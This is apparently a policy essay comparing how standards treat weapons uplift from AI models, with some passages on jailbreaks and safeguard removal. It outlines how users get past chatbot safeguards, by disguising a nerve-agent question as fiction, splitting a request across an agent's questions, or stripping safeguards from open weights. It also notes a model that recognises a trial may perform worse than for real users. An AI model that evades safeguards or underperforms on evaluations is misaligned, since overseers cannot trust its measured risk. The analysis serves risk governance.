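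ISO 20688-2, *Biotechnology — Nucleic acid synthesis* (2024), is mainly about the quality of synthetic DNA, including its purity and whether its sequence is correct. But its sixth clause sets biosafety and biosecurity requirements, with a subclause on screening sequences. In *Taking Stock of the biosecurity landscape*, a presentation for IBBIS, an organisation that promotes biosecurity standards, Peresson (2025) explains that suppliers should screen customers as well as sequences, using a length of 50 base pairs (the "letters" of double-stranded DNA) for sequence screening. Peresson finds few details on how to do this. Even so, ISO 20688-2, unlike the machinery and car standards, gives a supplier some responsibility for what its customers might do with a faultless product.

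A third part, which ISO registered as a proposal on 17 June 2026, may fill in the details. According to ISO's *Biotechnology — Nucleic acid synthesis* (2026), it would extend to RNA, single-stranded DNA and benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. It would also cover checks on the intended use, orders split into pieces and the reporting of suspicious cases. The scope is not quite clear about whether the document would give guidance or set requirements. It begins by offering "implementation guidance" and ends by requiring suppliers to screen sequences before making them, while creating no legal obligations.

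Governments are beginning to supply those obligations. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy for researchers who receive federal money for the life sciences. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by an American non-profit that campaigns for wider legislation, sets out the main rules:

- Funded researchers may buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines only from certified suppliers.
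- Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, with a system that the US standards institute NIST has verified.
- They must verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- A benchtop machine must refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked.

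A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The rule for benchtop DNA machines resembles the lock imagined earlier to stop the press from making gun parts. The method suits DNA better because a computer can compare a sequence with known dangerous ones, whereas a metal bracket may look the same whether it is for a shelf or a gun.

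*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report based on coverage in *Science*, quotes American experts who welcome the new US policy on synthetic DNA but see gaps in it. Kevin Esvelt points out that a buyer could split an order among several suppliers into pieces too short to screen, and that the policy doesn't cover privately funded buyers. Gigi Gronvall worries about benchtop machines already in use, which manufacturers may, but need not, exchange or buy back. She also notes that people can alter DNA without synthesising it. Drew Endy doubts whether NIST will have enough money for the work it has to do in a short time.

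Two bills in Congress could extend screening to private customers, and NTI wants a combined version to cover all suppliers. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. Hopkins expects that American market-access rules could lead foreign suppliers to screen even without a treaty.

### How much screening is enough?

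*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) proposes that by 2030 more than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Another goal is to keep attackers uncertain about which suppliers might let an order through.

A calculation shows why the uncertainty matters. Suppose 80% of suppliers screen, and each catches 90% of dangerous orders. An attacker who picks one supplier at random has a 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% chance of being caught, but one who knows which suppliers don't screen can order from them and avoid screening entirely. As with speed limiters on lorries, partial coverage works much less well against people who can choose an option that isn't covered.

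Screening mostly burdens legitimate customers. If 10 orders in a million are malicious and screening catches 9 of them, but also flags 1% of the harmless ones, about 10,000 innocent orders need a second look, or over 1,100 for each attacker caught. These figures are invented, but any search for something very rare has this problem. Monrad and colleagues therefore want access to remain cheap and easy for legitimate customers. Esvelt also expects the American policy to create a great deal of work for university biosafety officers.

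Suppliers who screen are also at a disadvantage against competitors who avoid the expense. A rule tied to federal money reduces this disadvantage but does not remove it, because a firm with only private customers can ignore the rule. Major American suppliers have endorsed legislation that would cover the whole market, according to NTI.

### Access, custody and surroundings

| Field | Who carries the main duty | What triggers it | What legitimate users pay |
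|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles and crowds | City or site owner | A judgement that the site is at risk, or local law | Barriers, detours, controlled access |
| Nuclear security | Operator, under rules set by the state | Holding nuclear or other radioactive material | Guards, staff checks, secrecy |
| Nuclear safeguards | State, with accounts kept by the operator | A safeguards agreement | Record-keeping and inspections |
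| Laboratory biosecurity | Organisation holding the material | Work with hazardous biological material | Locked stores, inventories, staff checks |
| Synthetic DNA | Supplier, and in the US the funded buyer | An order, or federal funding | Identity checks, delays, false alarms |

These duties apply even when a product has no defect and nobody has tampered with it. They control who can obtain the product, who looks after it, or what is placed around it. The DNA supplier is the only manufacturer in the table with a duty concerning its customers' plans. It has a practical advantage over the others because it sees every order before filling it. A carmaker doesn't know where a driver is going, and a press maker may have sold the press twenty years ago.

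Custody works best for things that are scarce and easy to count. Plutonium is heavy, hard to make and kept at a limited number of sites, so inspectors can check the stock against their records. There are too many cars to guard, so cities protect crowds instead. Microbes are an intermediate case, because a thief can take a drop from a vial and grow more without changing the number of vials in the inventory.

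Information is harder still to control. Someone who copies a DNA sequence leaves the original where it was, so an inventory check would not detect the copying. (AI models are also files, so it is uncertain how far such regimes would suit them.) Screening applies when a company or machine turns the sequence into a physical product, so it can protect people only while most of those who want dangerous DNA need a supplier or a controlled machine to make it.

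## How do AI standards treat malicious use today?

Suppliers of synthetic DNA have some responsibility for what their customers are planning. Most AI standards place less responsibility on AI model developers, although they cover many other kinds of AI risk.

Suppose a company offers a chatbot that answers questions about chemistry. If a student asks how to dilute an acid, gets a wrong answer and is burned, the harm is accidental. If an intruder alters the chatbot's training data so that it recommends dangerous mixtures, that is an attack on the product, here a model. If someone asks the unaltered chatbot for help with a nerve agent and gets good advice, that is harmful use of a working product. Weapons uplift is how much the advice adds to what that person could do without it.

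AI specialists have partly inherited the older division between safety and security. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, point to a US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems that explicitly excluded research on securing them against adversaries. A Defense Department agency funded that research through its own programme. NIST's general framework for AI risk also lists safety and security as separate characteristics. Qi and colleagues worry that when researchers call for "AI safety" rules, assuming the term covers attackers, policymakers used to the narrower meaning will leave attackers out.

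### Management, risk and impact

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, not for the AI itself. The organisation must assess how its systems could affect individuals, groups and societies, including through "foreseeable misuse". This phrase applies whatever the user's motive, so it can cover malicious uses such as developing a nerve agent. An annex also suggests safety and security as objectives for the organisation to consider.

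However, the organisation designs the assessment and decides what to do about the results. An auditor would check that the chatbot company had a suitable process and followed it. The company could get its certificate without the auditor ever asking the chatbot about nerve agents.

ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) gives guidance on managing AI risks and adapts ISO 31000, a general risk management standard. It mentions poisoned training data, hostile inputs and stolen models as security problems particular to AI. It also advises organisations to consider the consequences for individuals and society separately from those for the business. A chatbot company can therefore count the harm to someone poisoned by one of its users, even if the victim never dealt with the company, as a consequence separate from any harm to its business. This is harder to do under IEC 62443.

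ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) explains how to conduct an impact assessment. It advises assessors to describe both intended and unintended uses, and to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as system failures. The standard is guidance, so these steps are not mandatory.

A conscientious company could use these three documents to examine all three chatbot cases. But the documents are written for every kind of AI, from chatbots to parcel-sorting software, and don't explain how to find out whether a model would be much help to a poisoner.

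### AI in safety functions

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, covers AI used in a safety function, non-AI safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to develop safety functions.

On the factory press from the earlier sections, the AI might be a camera system that stops the ram when it recognises a hand. If it fails to recognise a hand in an unusual glove, that is an accident, which is the kind of problem the report is about. The report also discusses how to make AI resistant to deliberately malicious inputs, which would include a pattern someone prints on the glove to make the system overlook the hand.

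The chemistry chatbot performs no safety function and controls no equipment, so its misuse to make a nerve agent is outside the report's scope. The report's successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was still in preparation in 2025. It is to include requirements, but these would have little relevance to the chatbot company because the subject is still functional safety.

### Attacks on AI systems

ETSI EN 304 223 sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems, from design to disposal. It grew out of a British government code of practice. It addresses threats such as poisoned training data and instructions hidden in documents that an AI system reads, so it covers an intruder who attacks a chatbot company's systems. It covers accidents only in part, by requiring systems to withstand unexpected inputs and failures. For harmful use, developers and operators are expected to tell users which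 uses are prohibited, but this is unlikely to stop someone who wants a chatbot's help to poison a person.

The European draft on the same subject is prEN 18282, CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*. It supports the EU AI Act's cybersecurity requirements for high-risk AI systems. These are mainly systems for uses listed in the Act, such as selecting job applicants, and safety components in certain products. A general chatbot is not usually high-risk, but its provider may still apply the draft.

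CEN and CENELEC arrange the measures by type of attack: poisoning the data, poisoning the model, feeding it deceptive inputs, extracting confidential information and exploiting flaws in the model. The provider has to consider how to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve each type of attack, and how to limit its consequences.

The draft defines cybersecurity for AI systems as making them resilient against "malicious third parties exploiting the system's vulnerabilities". This could cover someone asking a chatbot a plain question about nerve agents, even though that does not seem to exploit a vulnerability. The draft's definition of a model flaw includes weaknesses that arise from "insufficient constraints on model behaviour". If the company never trained the chatbot to refuse such questions, an assessor could call that a flaw and the question an exploitation of it.

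Under this reading, the draft covers the harmful use but not its victim. CEN and CENELEC define cybersecurity risk as loss or disruption from an incident affecting the AI system, and a note mentions harm to an organisation. According to the introduction, attacks can also harm health and safety. An assessor who followed the definition would still be more likely to record the damage to the system than the poisoning.

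The draft went out on 7 May 2026 for enquiry, the stage at which national members comment and vote. A standards catalogue lists publication for 12 January 2027.

NIST is working on a common vocabulary for such attacks. In November 2026 NIST (2026) published a draft classification of attacks on AI systems, especially those that act as agents, and asked for comments by 18 December. (NIST now writes "SI", for "super intelligence", where it used to write "AI".)

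### The AI Act's definition of misuse

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to assess the risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. It defines such misuse as use of a system in a way that is "not in accordance with its intended purpose" but that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems", including other AI systems.

Guide 51 refers instead to "readily predictable" human behaviour. The Act's test is probably easier to meet, since a provider who thinks carefully can foresee some behaviour that is not readily predictable. The Act's definition is also circular, because it uses "reasonably foreseeable" to define reasonably foreseeable misuse.

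Guide 51 has no counterpart to the Act's reference to other systems. Suppose someone's AI agent splits a request for help making a nerve agent into twenty harmless-looking questions and puts them to the chatbot. The Act's definition covers this even if the person who started the AI agent did not foresee how it would do the task.

The two definitions also treat the supplier's intentions differently. Under the Act, the intended purpose depends on the provider's promotional material, sales statements and technical documentation as well as its instructions. If a company advertises that its chatbot can answer any chemistry question, it could hardly cite a cautious manual as proof that it intended the chatbot only for school exercises.

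But if the chatbot is meant to answer any question, asking it about nerve agents is arguably intended use rather than misuse. If the provider's instructions forbid such questions, asking them becomes misuse, which the provider must consider if it is reasonably foreseeable. The distinction matters less than it might, because the provider of a high-risk system must also assess the risks of intended use.

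CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), or prEN 18228, is the draft standard on this part of the Act. It repeats the definition almost word for word and adds two notes. One extends foreseeable behaviour to "all types of relevant users". Under the other, misuse "can be intentional or unintentional", which could include malicious misuse. ISO 14971, on medical devices, has a similar note.

The rest of the draft follows the product safety approach, with much the same steps as Guide 51. The draft covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and is expressly "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations", so it takes better account of a poisoning victim than prEN 18282 does. The draft requires the provider to set criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify the levels.

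Under CEN and CENELEC's prEN 18282, the provider can make the cybersecurity risks it finds part of its overall risk management, so it can trace how altered training data might affect the chatbot's users. This resembles the cooperation between safety and security teams that IEC TR 63069 recommends.

The draft on risk management is not yet a standard. Germany's public enquiry on it ran from 11 September to 11 November 2026, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). Another standard for the Act, CEN's *Artificial intelligence*, which covers quality management, completed formal approval in June 2026.

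To speed up work for the Act, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted a temporary exception that lets them skip the final vote if the enquiry is positive and deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version. If they used this exception for prEN 18228, a national member that had asked for a clear sentence on malicious use would have to wait for the next version.

Providers of general-purpose models may use the Act's code of practice to show that they comply. One chapter of the code covers both safety and security.

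### NIST AI 800-1: misuse as the main subject

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025) is the fullest treatment of harmful use. It is a draft of voluntary guidelines from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which was part of NIST. It defines misuse risk as the risk that someone will deliberately misuse an AI model to cause harm. "Misuse" here means much the same as it does in laboratory biosecurity, and something quite different from the operator carelessness it refers to in ISO 12100. A footnote in the guidelines excludes "accidental AI harms to public safety", so they don't cover the student with the acid burn.

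A dual-use foundation model is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), and could be very good at tasks that seriously endanger the public, such as making it substantially easier for non-experts to produce chemical or biological weapons. A model still counts if its developer has added safeguards. Smaller specialised models do not count, although the U.S. AI Safety Institute acknowledges that many of them can also be misused.

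The guidelines cover only **marginal risk**, which is the risk that a model adds to what people could already do with other tools. Suppose 200 people a year seriously try to make a certain poison, and 2% of them, or 4 people, succeed with textbooks and search engines. If a chatbot raises the success rate to 3%, 6 people succeed, so the marginal risk is 2 more successes a year.

The chatbot might also encourage people to try who otherwise never would have. If 300 people try and 3% succeed, there are 9 successes and the marginal risk is 5. A developer that tested only how much the chatbot helps each person would miss more than half of the increase. Under the guidelines, developers should therefore consider how many malicious actors there may be, and their motives and abilities.

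**Seven objectives.** The guidelines have seven objectives, supported by 20 practices. For the chatbot company, they would mean roughly the following.

| Objective | What the chatbot company would do |
|---|---|
| Identify potential misuse risk | Before training, work out who might want a nerve agent, which tasks they face and where the model could help |
| Plan to manage misuse risk | Match safeguards to the expected capabilities, and decide what to do if they prove inadequate |
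| Protect the model from unauthorised access, if necessary | Guard the model's files against thieves and malicious employees |
| Measure misuse risk | Test the model's abilities, and have a team try to get past its safeguards |
| Mitigate misuse risk before deployment | Add safeguards, assess the remaining risk, and change or delay the release if it is too high |
| Monitor and respond to misuse | Look for misuse, prepare for incidents and reward people who report flaws |
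| Disclose practices | Publish test methods and results, and report verified misuse |

Assessing misuse starts with threat profiles, each of which describes a possible attacker, the harm, and the chain of tasks that leads to it. Making a weapon also takes materials, equipment and practical skill, so good advice from a model may remove only one of several obstacles. The U.S. AI Safety Institute notes that existing controls on physical materials may matter much more than the model.

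Before a model exists, the company looks at similar models already in use. Once the model exists, the company can use cheap automated tests to show that it lacks a dangerous ability. If the results are unclear or worrying, the company moves on to more precise and expensive tests. Testers should try to get the model to perform as well as it can, for example by adjusting their questions or training it further, since an attacker might do the same.

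The red team that tests the safeguards should be independent of the developer and know at least as much about the model as an attacker would. If the team has less time or expertise than a real attacker, the developer can compensate by making the team's task easier. The test may also replace a harmful task with a harmless one that is no harder, since failure at a harder task would be little evidence that an attacker would fail at the real one.

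Before release, the company considers leaving a margin of safety between the risk it estimated and the risk it expects in the real world, because attackers keep learning after testing ends. The margin should be larger for severe or uncertain risks. The guidelines also suggest offering a model through a controlled online service before letting anyone download it, because the developer has very limited means of withdrawing copies once they are widespread.

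The most demanding recommendation concerns model theft. A company that relies on keeping a model confidential to prevent misuse should develop it only when the risk of unauthorised access is sufficiently low, and should adjust or halt development if that risk rises.

The guidelines leave the acceptable level of risk to each organisation's own "risk tolerances". As with IEC 62443, the people at risk, in this case from a nerve agent, have no part in that decision. The U.S. AI Safety Institute also acknowledges that safeguards are often "brittle", that good tests of them are scarce, and that a model that does well in a simple test may be much less useful in realistic conditions.

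The guidelines give tasks to other organizations as well as developers. Cloud companies can protect model files, platforms that host models can monitor misuse, and government agencies can prosecute offenders and prepare society for attacks. Nuclear security divides the work in much the same way, but the AI guidelines are voluntary and no inspector checks the result.

### Was NIST AI 800-1 finalised?

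NIST does not appear to have published a final version of NIST AI 800-1 by early December 2026. It released the first draft in July 2024 and, after comments from more than 70 experts, an expanded second draft in January 2025. The second draft has a new appendix on measuring risk, and other appendices apply the guidelines to chemical, biological and cyber misuse. Comments closed on 15 March 2025, and the only later step listed in Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* is the processing of those comments.

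Politics may explain part of the delay. The guidelines are based partly on an executive order that President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025, five days after the second comment period opened. The institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The centre has since turned to methods of evaluation. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft, AI 800-2, on automated testing of language models and agents, with comments due by 31 March 2026. On 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a consultation, running until 22 February 2027, on another draft, SP 2400-801. Its subject is very close to the example of the chatbot and the nerve agent. But managing misuse also requires developers to know what to do when an evaluation finds large uplift.

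### Is a jailbreak an attack?

A jailbreak is an input written to get a model past its safeguards. For example, the poisoner might disguise the question about nerve agents as a request for help with a novel. Using a jailbreak is like defeating the lock that stopped the press from making gun parts. By that comparison, it is an attack on the product.

CEN and CENELEC's draft on cybersecurity defines direct prompt injection as an attack in which someone gives an AI system crafted instructions to influence its behaviour "contrary to its intended use". Under this definition, a customer who jailbreaks a system is an attacker. The U.S. AI Safety Institute instead classifies jailbreaking as misuse. A jailbreaker has legitimate access and puts it to an unauthorised use, whereas unauthorised access generally means breaking in without any right of entry.

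Both descriptions are useful because they answer different questions. Critics of jailbreak research have argued that the answers jailbreaks produce, such as instructions for building a bomb, are too naive to be dangerous. Qi and colleagues reply that the safeguard is a critical property of the system, so breaking it is a security failure even if little harm follows. They add that this research prepares developers for more capable models. Their reply has become stronger since 2024 because models have improved greatly.

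A jailbreak that produces useless advice is a security failure with little misuse risk. A plain question that gets an excellent answer may help a poisoner far more without any security failure. Counting only successful jailbreaks would miss the second case. If a company measured only harm, it might leave a broken safeguard unrepaired until a better model made it dangerous.

Intent doesn't determine the classification either. Qi and colleagues note that some people try to make a model misbehave out of curiosity or for amusement. They also find that safeguards can reduce accidental harm even when determined attackers get around them, so a company should report results for accidental harm and for determined attacks separately.

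### Proposals for frontier models

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. As of early December 2026, neither SC 42, the AI committee of ISO and IEC, nor JTC 21, its European counterpart, appears to have publicly proposed a standard on the misuse of these models. Their general work on risk and testing could still affect such models. In the United States, NIST has been preparing "zero drafts", early texts meant to help develop standards. The first two topics were AI testing and the documentation of models and datasets, and NIST wants the testing text to fit with ISO/IEC standards.

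American work on incidents comes closer to treating the three chatbot cases together. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes a report on a May 2026 meeting of more than 400 participants. The report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harms from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. One proposal is to update NIST's guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents. The update would help a company that discovers a poisoner among its users, but the report sets no requirements.

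Frontier developers may also end up writing standards themselves. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports on a White House plan involving six of them. Under the plan, the Director of National Intelligence may allow industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, but the plan does not require them to do so. The organisation might work faster than an international committee, and its members know their models well, but they would be writing the rules for their own products.

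### Coverage in late 2026

The table gives the answers for each document. A dash means that the document does not cover the conduct. The three dashes are for harmful use in TR 5469 and accidental harm in prEN 18282 and NIST AI 800-1.

| Document | Status | Accidental harm | Attacks on the model | Harmful use of a working model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published 2023 | Covered by the impact assessment | Covered in general terms | Covered if foreseeable; no method given |
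| ISO/IEC 23894 | Published 2023; guidance | Covered | Covered, with AI-specific examples | Can be included; no method given |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Published 2025; guidance | Covered | Can be included as a cause of harm | Covered if reasonably foreseeable |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published 2024; successor TS 22440 in preparation in 2025 | Covered for safety functions and AI-controlled equipment | Malicious inputs covered | — |
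| ETSI EN 304 223 | Published | Partly covered | Covered | Only awareness of prohibited uses |
| prEN 18228 | Draft | Covered | Can be included, using prEN 18282 | Not excluded; misuse can be intentional |
| prEN 18282 | Draft | — | Covered | Jailbreaks covered; plain requests doubtful |
| NIST AI 800-1 | Second draft, January 2025; not finalised | — | Covered where unauthorised access adds to misuse risk | Covered in detail, for large general-purpose models |

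## Which standards family should govern weapons uplift from AI models?

NIST AI 800-1, the most complete guidance on the misuse of AI models, is an unfinished, non-binding draft. It is therefore still undecided whether weapons uplift belongs under product safety, security, weapons control or a standard of its own. The answer depends on how much uplift models give and how people obtain it.

### Measuring uplift

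Across everyone who might try to make a particular weapon in a year, the uplift from a model is

added successes = attempts × (success rate with the model − success rate without it).

In an example with invented numbers, 20 groups a year try to make a biological weapon, and a model raises their success rate from 0.1% to 0.4%. The model then adds 20 × (0.004 − 0.001) = 0.06 successes a year, or about one every 17 years. If each success killed 1,000 people on average, the model would add 60 expected deaths a year, although in most years nobody would die.

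If the model also raised the number of attempts from 20 to 30, it would add 0.10 successes a year (30 × 0.004 − 20 × 0.001) instead of 0.06.

Researchers can test only part of this formula. In a trial, they can compare success rates, usually at one stage of the work, but they can't count would-be attackers or measure how often they succeed today. Most trials therefore report a ratio. The model in the example quadruples the success rate, but the same ratio would add only 0.0006 successes a year if the starting rate were 0.001%.

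### What trials with people have found

The best-known laboratory trial found no clear uplift. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups in the summer of 2025. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous exchanges. For eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together simulate making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with access to models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

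The other results are more mixed. Of the people with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of those without, though the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. After seeing how few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that a model makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean that models lower the chance of success, to 2.62.

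The trial was too small to be conclusive because the tasks were harder than the researchers expected. They had planned for completion rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, both of which a real attacker would have to do.

People disagreed about why the models had helped so little. Some pointed to tacit knowledge, the practical skill acquired only by doing the work. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. The original analysis counted 56 people with models as having completed a computer-based planning step correctly, but only 29 of them went on to use a workable plan in the laboratory. Since 12 people succeeded,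 the success rate at the practical stage could be as high as 41% (12 of 29), not 21% (12 of 56). Wrong advice from the models therefore explains part of the failure, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) warn biosecurity professionals not to rely on attackers' lack of practical skill as a protection. They argue that the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory skills.

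Uplift is much clearer in work at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they outperformed experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so participants were not getting all the help available. However, an attacker needs other things besides correct answers.

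Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, has studied a task between these two. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, non-experts with access to models were almost five times as likely to write feasible laboratory instructions for recreating a virus as those with only the internet.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that users with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases, reported by Anthropic, in which scientists used its Claude models for worrying biological research. In its assessment of a model called Mythos 5, Anthropic concludes that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced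 threat actors", although it places the model below its threshold for help with novel weapons.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes biological uplift as uneven and limited to particular stages of the work, which fits these results. It also identifies a problem for future trials: a model that recognises a trial may perform worse than it would for a real user, so a low score could be misleading.

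Developers' own trials have mostly been small. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025), part of a comparison of seven AI companies, listed one trial by Anthropic and none by the other six. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, which Anthropic chose as the most easily accessible alternative to a model.

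"Uplift" means something different when the baseline is another model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether a new model, Beam, gives a novice more help with planning than Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. Reflection acknowledges that the results are not statistically significant and that the study involved no laboratory work. This comparison helps show whether one more release makes things worse. But suppose three developers in turn each raise the success rate in the earlier example by 0.1 percentage points over the previous model. Each adds 0.02 successes a year and can call its contribution small, but together they add the full 0.06. Any standard on uplift would have to fix the baseline, because otherwise each developer will measure from the previous developer's release.

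### Four routes to the same help

Somebody who wants a model's help with a weapon can get it in four ways:

1. **Compliance.** The user asks, and the model answers.
2. **Jailbreak.** The user gets past the model's safeguards.
3. **Theft.** Somebody steals the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, and runs a private copy.
4. **Open weights.** The developer publishes the weights, and somebody lawfully downloads them and removes the safeguards.

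The victims of the weapon would not notice any difference, but a standards committee would.

To comply with Guide 51, a developer would first identify the likely users and the other people affected, including the victims of an attack. On the wide reading of the guide, a request for help with a weapon is reasonably foreseeable misuse. The developer would then estimate the risk, perhaps with the formula above, and compare it with what society tolerates. If the risk were too high, the best remedy would be a model that never learned the dangerous material. Training the model to refuse and filtering its answers are guards, which come second, followed by terms of use that forbid weapons work.

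Carmakers' threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) does not cover a model that helps someone build a weapon by answering a question. Nobody has compromised the model, so the analyst has no threat scenario. The same is true when a driver steers an intact car into a crowd.

Compliance may also be the easiest route for an attacker. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty obtaining information relevant to misuse, despite the safeguards. They were working on test questions and had no harmful plan to disclose, but a careful attacker would not disclose one either.

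A TARA fits a jailbreak much better. The asset is the safeguard, the property is its integrity, and the attack path is the series of inputs that defeats it. On the car standard's example scale, a jailbreak scores 4 if the user needs a few days (1 point), moderate skill (3), and only public information, unlimited access and an ordinary computer (0 each). Any score up to 13 counts as highly feasible. This scale is too coarse for AI, though. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes two models, released six months apart, one of which took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as the other. If that meant 40 hours rather than one hour, the score would rise by at most one point.

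Under Guide 51, a jailbreak is much like taping a machine's gate switch to defeat it. The designer should expect such misuse and rely on guards as little as possible.

Theft of the weights is the clearest security case of the four. The weights are an asset whose confidentiality matters, and the analyst can trace each path to them, through a break-in or a dishonest employee. Guide 51 fits awkwardly because a thief is hardly a user, but its order of remedies still makes sense. Filters that run on the developer's computers don't restrict a thief who has the weights, but the thief can't extract knowledge that the model never had.

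Someone who downloads an open-weight model is entitled to have it, and if the licence allows changes, removing the safeguards breaks no rule. An analyst could still compare this to an owner disabling a car's speed limiter, which Breier and Hou count as an attack when other people suffer. But the analyst would have few treatments to propose, since the developer can't monitor, repair or recall a private copy. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* says that AI agents can now help people remove safeguards from biological AI tools. Guide 51 leads to a decision before release, when the developer can still change the model or keep it private.

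| Route | Does anyone breach anything? | Guide 51 | TARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | No, except perhaps the terms of use | Works on the wide reading of misuse | Stops for lack of a threat scenario |
| Jailbreak | Yes, the safeguard | Works, as the defeat of a guard | Works, with a finer scale |
| Theft | Yes, the confidentiality of the weights | Awkward, since a thief is not a user | Works well |
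| Open weights | Only if the licence forbids the change | Works, but only before release | Can describe the tampering, with few treatments |

The routes also affect one another, because an attacker can choose the easiest. The institute reported in December 2025 that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones. A developer that guards its weights perfectly may therefore delay attackers by only a few months, unless the developers of open models keep the same dangerous knowledge out of their models.

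### Uplift as a product safety problem

Product safety standards have the advantage of starting with the person who gets hurt. They cover cases where a model complies with a harmful request, which involve no intruder, and they rank a model without dangerous knowledge above one that merely refuses to share it. A committee could extend them to model theft by copying IEC 61508, which requires analysts to consider malevolent action. Liability law in Europe is moving the same way. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) notes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats an AI system as a product and the company that provides it as the manufacturer.

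Singhal also uses Guide 51 to argue that leading AI developers mislabel security work as safety. These developers publish frontier safety frameworks, which set thresholds for dangerous abilities and promise safeguards for any model that crosses them. Singhal gives three reasons for classing this as security. The developer writes the policy, whereas in safety work, society decides which risks are tolerable. The policy covers the model and its perimeter, not everything that people do with it. And because attackers keep adapting, the work is never finished, whereas safety engineers can stop reducing a risk once what remains is tolerable.

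The first of these contrasts doesn't quite work as a test of what counts as security, because protecting a nuclear plant is still security even though a government defines the attackers it must withstand. Who sets the limit is separate from how engineers meet it. But Singhal has found a real fault in the frameworks, whatever we call them. Meta promises in its framework to proceed only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", and Meta itself decides which levels are acceptable.

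Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor deny that safety is a property of a model. The same explanation of how a virus enters a cell may help a vaccine researcher or an attacker. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a laboratory can't certify that a model is safe by testing it in isolation, just as an inspector can't tell from examining a press whether the parts it makes will end up in guns. According to Qi and colleagues, Heidy Khlaaf would separate alignment, systems safety and security, which AI researchers often conflate. Alignment is about whether a model does what people want and value. A model that refuses a request may be well aligned, but we learn little from that about the system around it.

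Guide 51 can accommodate much of this objection. It covers a product in use, its users and the people they affect, and a company that runs a chatbot controls the accounts, filters and monitoring as well as the model. The objection is much harder to answer for open weights, because the person who downloads them builds the rest of the system. It is weaker for requests for detailed help with producing a weapon than for general biology questions. Such help has very few innocent uses, so the developer can restrict it without knowing much about the person asking.

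A safety assessor must also estimate risk, which is difficult because nobody knows how many groups will try to make a weapon next year. The assessor could instead judge mainly by the severity of the harm, as the IET suggests for security work. That would justify strict controls on models that could help kill thousands of people, but a developer still would not know when to stop adding controls, because no society has yet agreed on a tolerable number of extra attacks.

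### Uplift as a security problem

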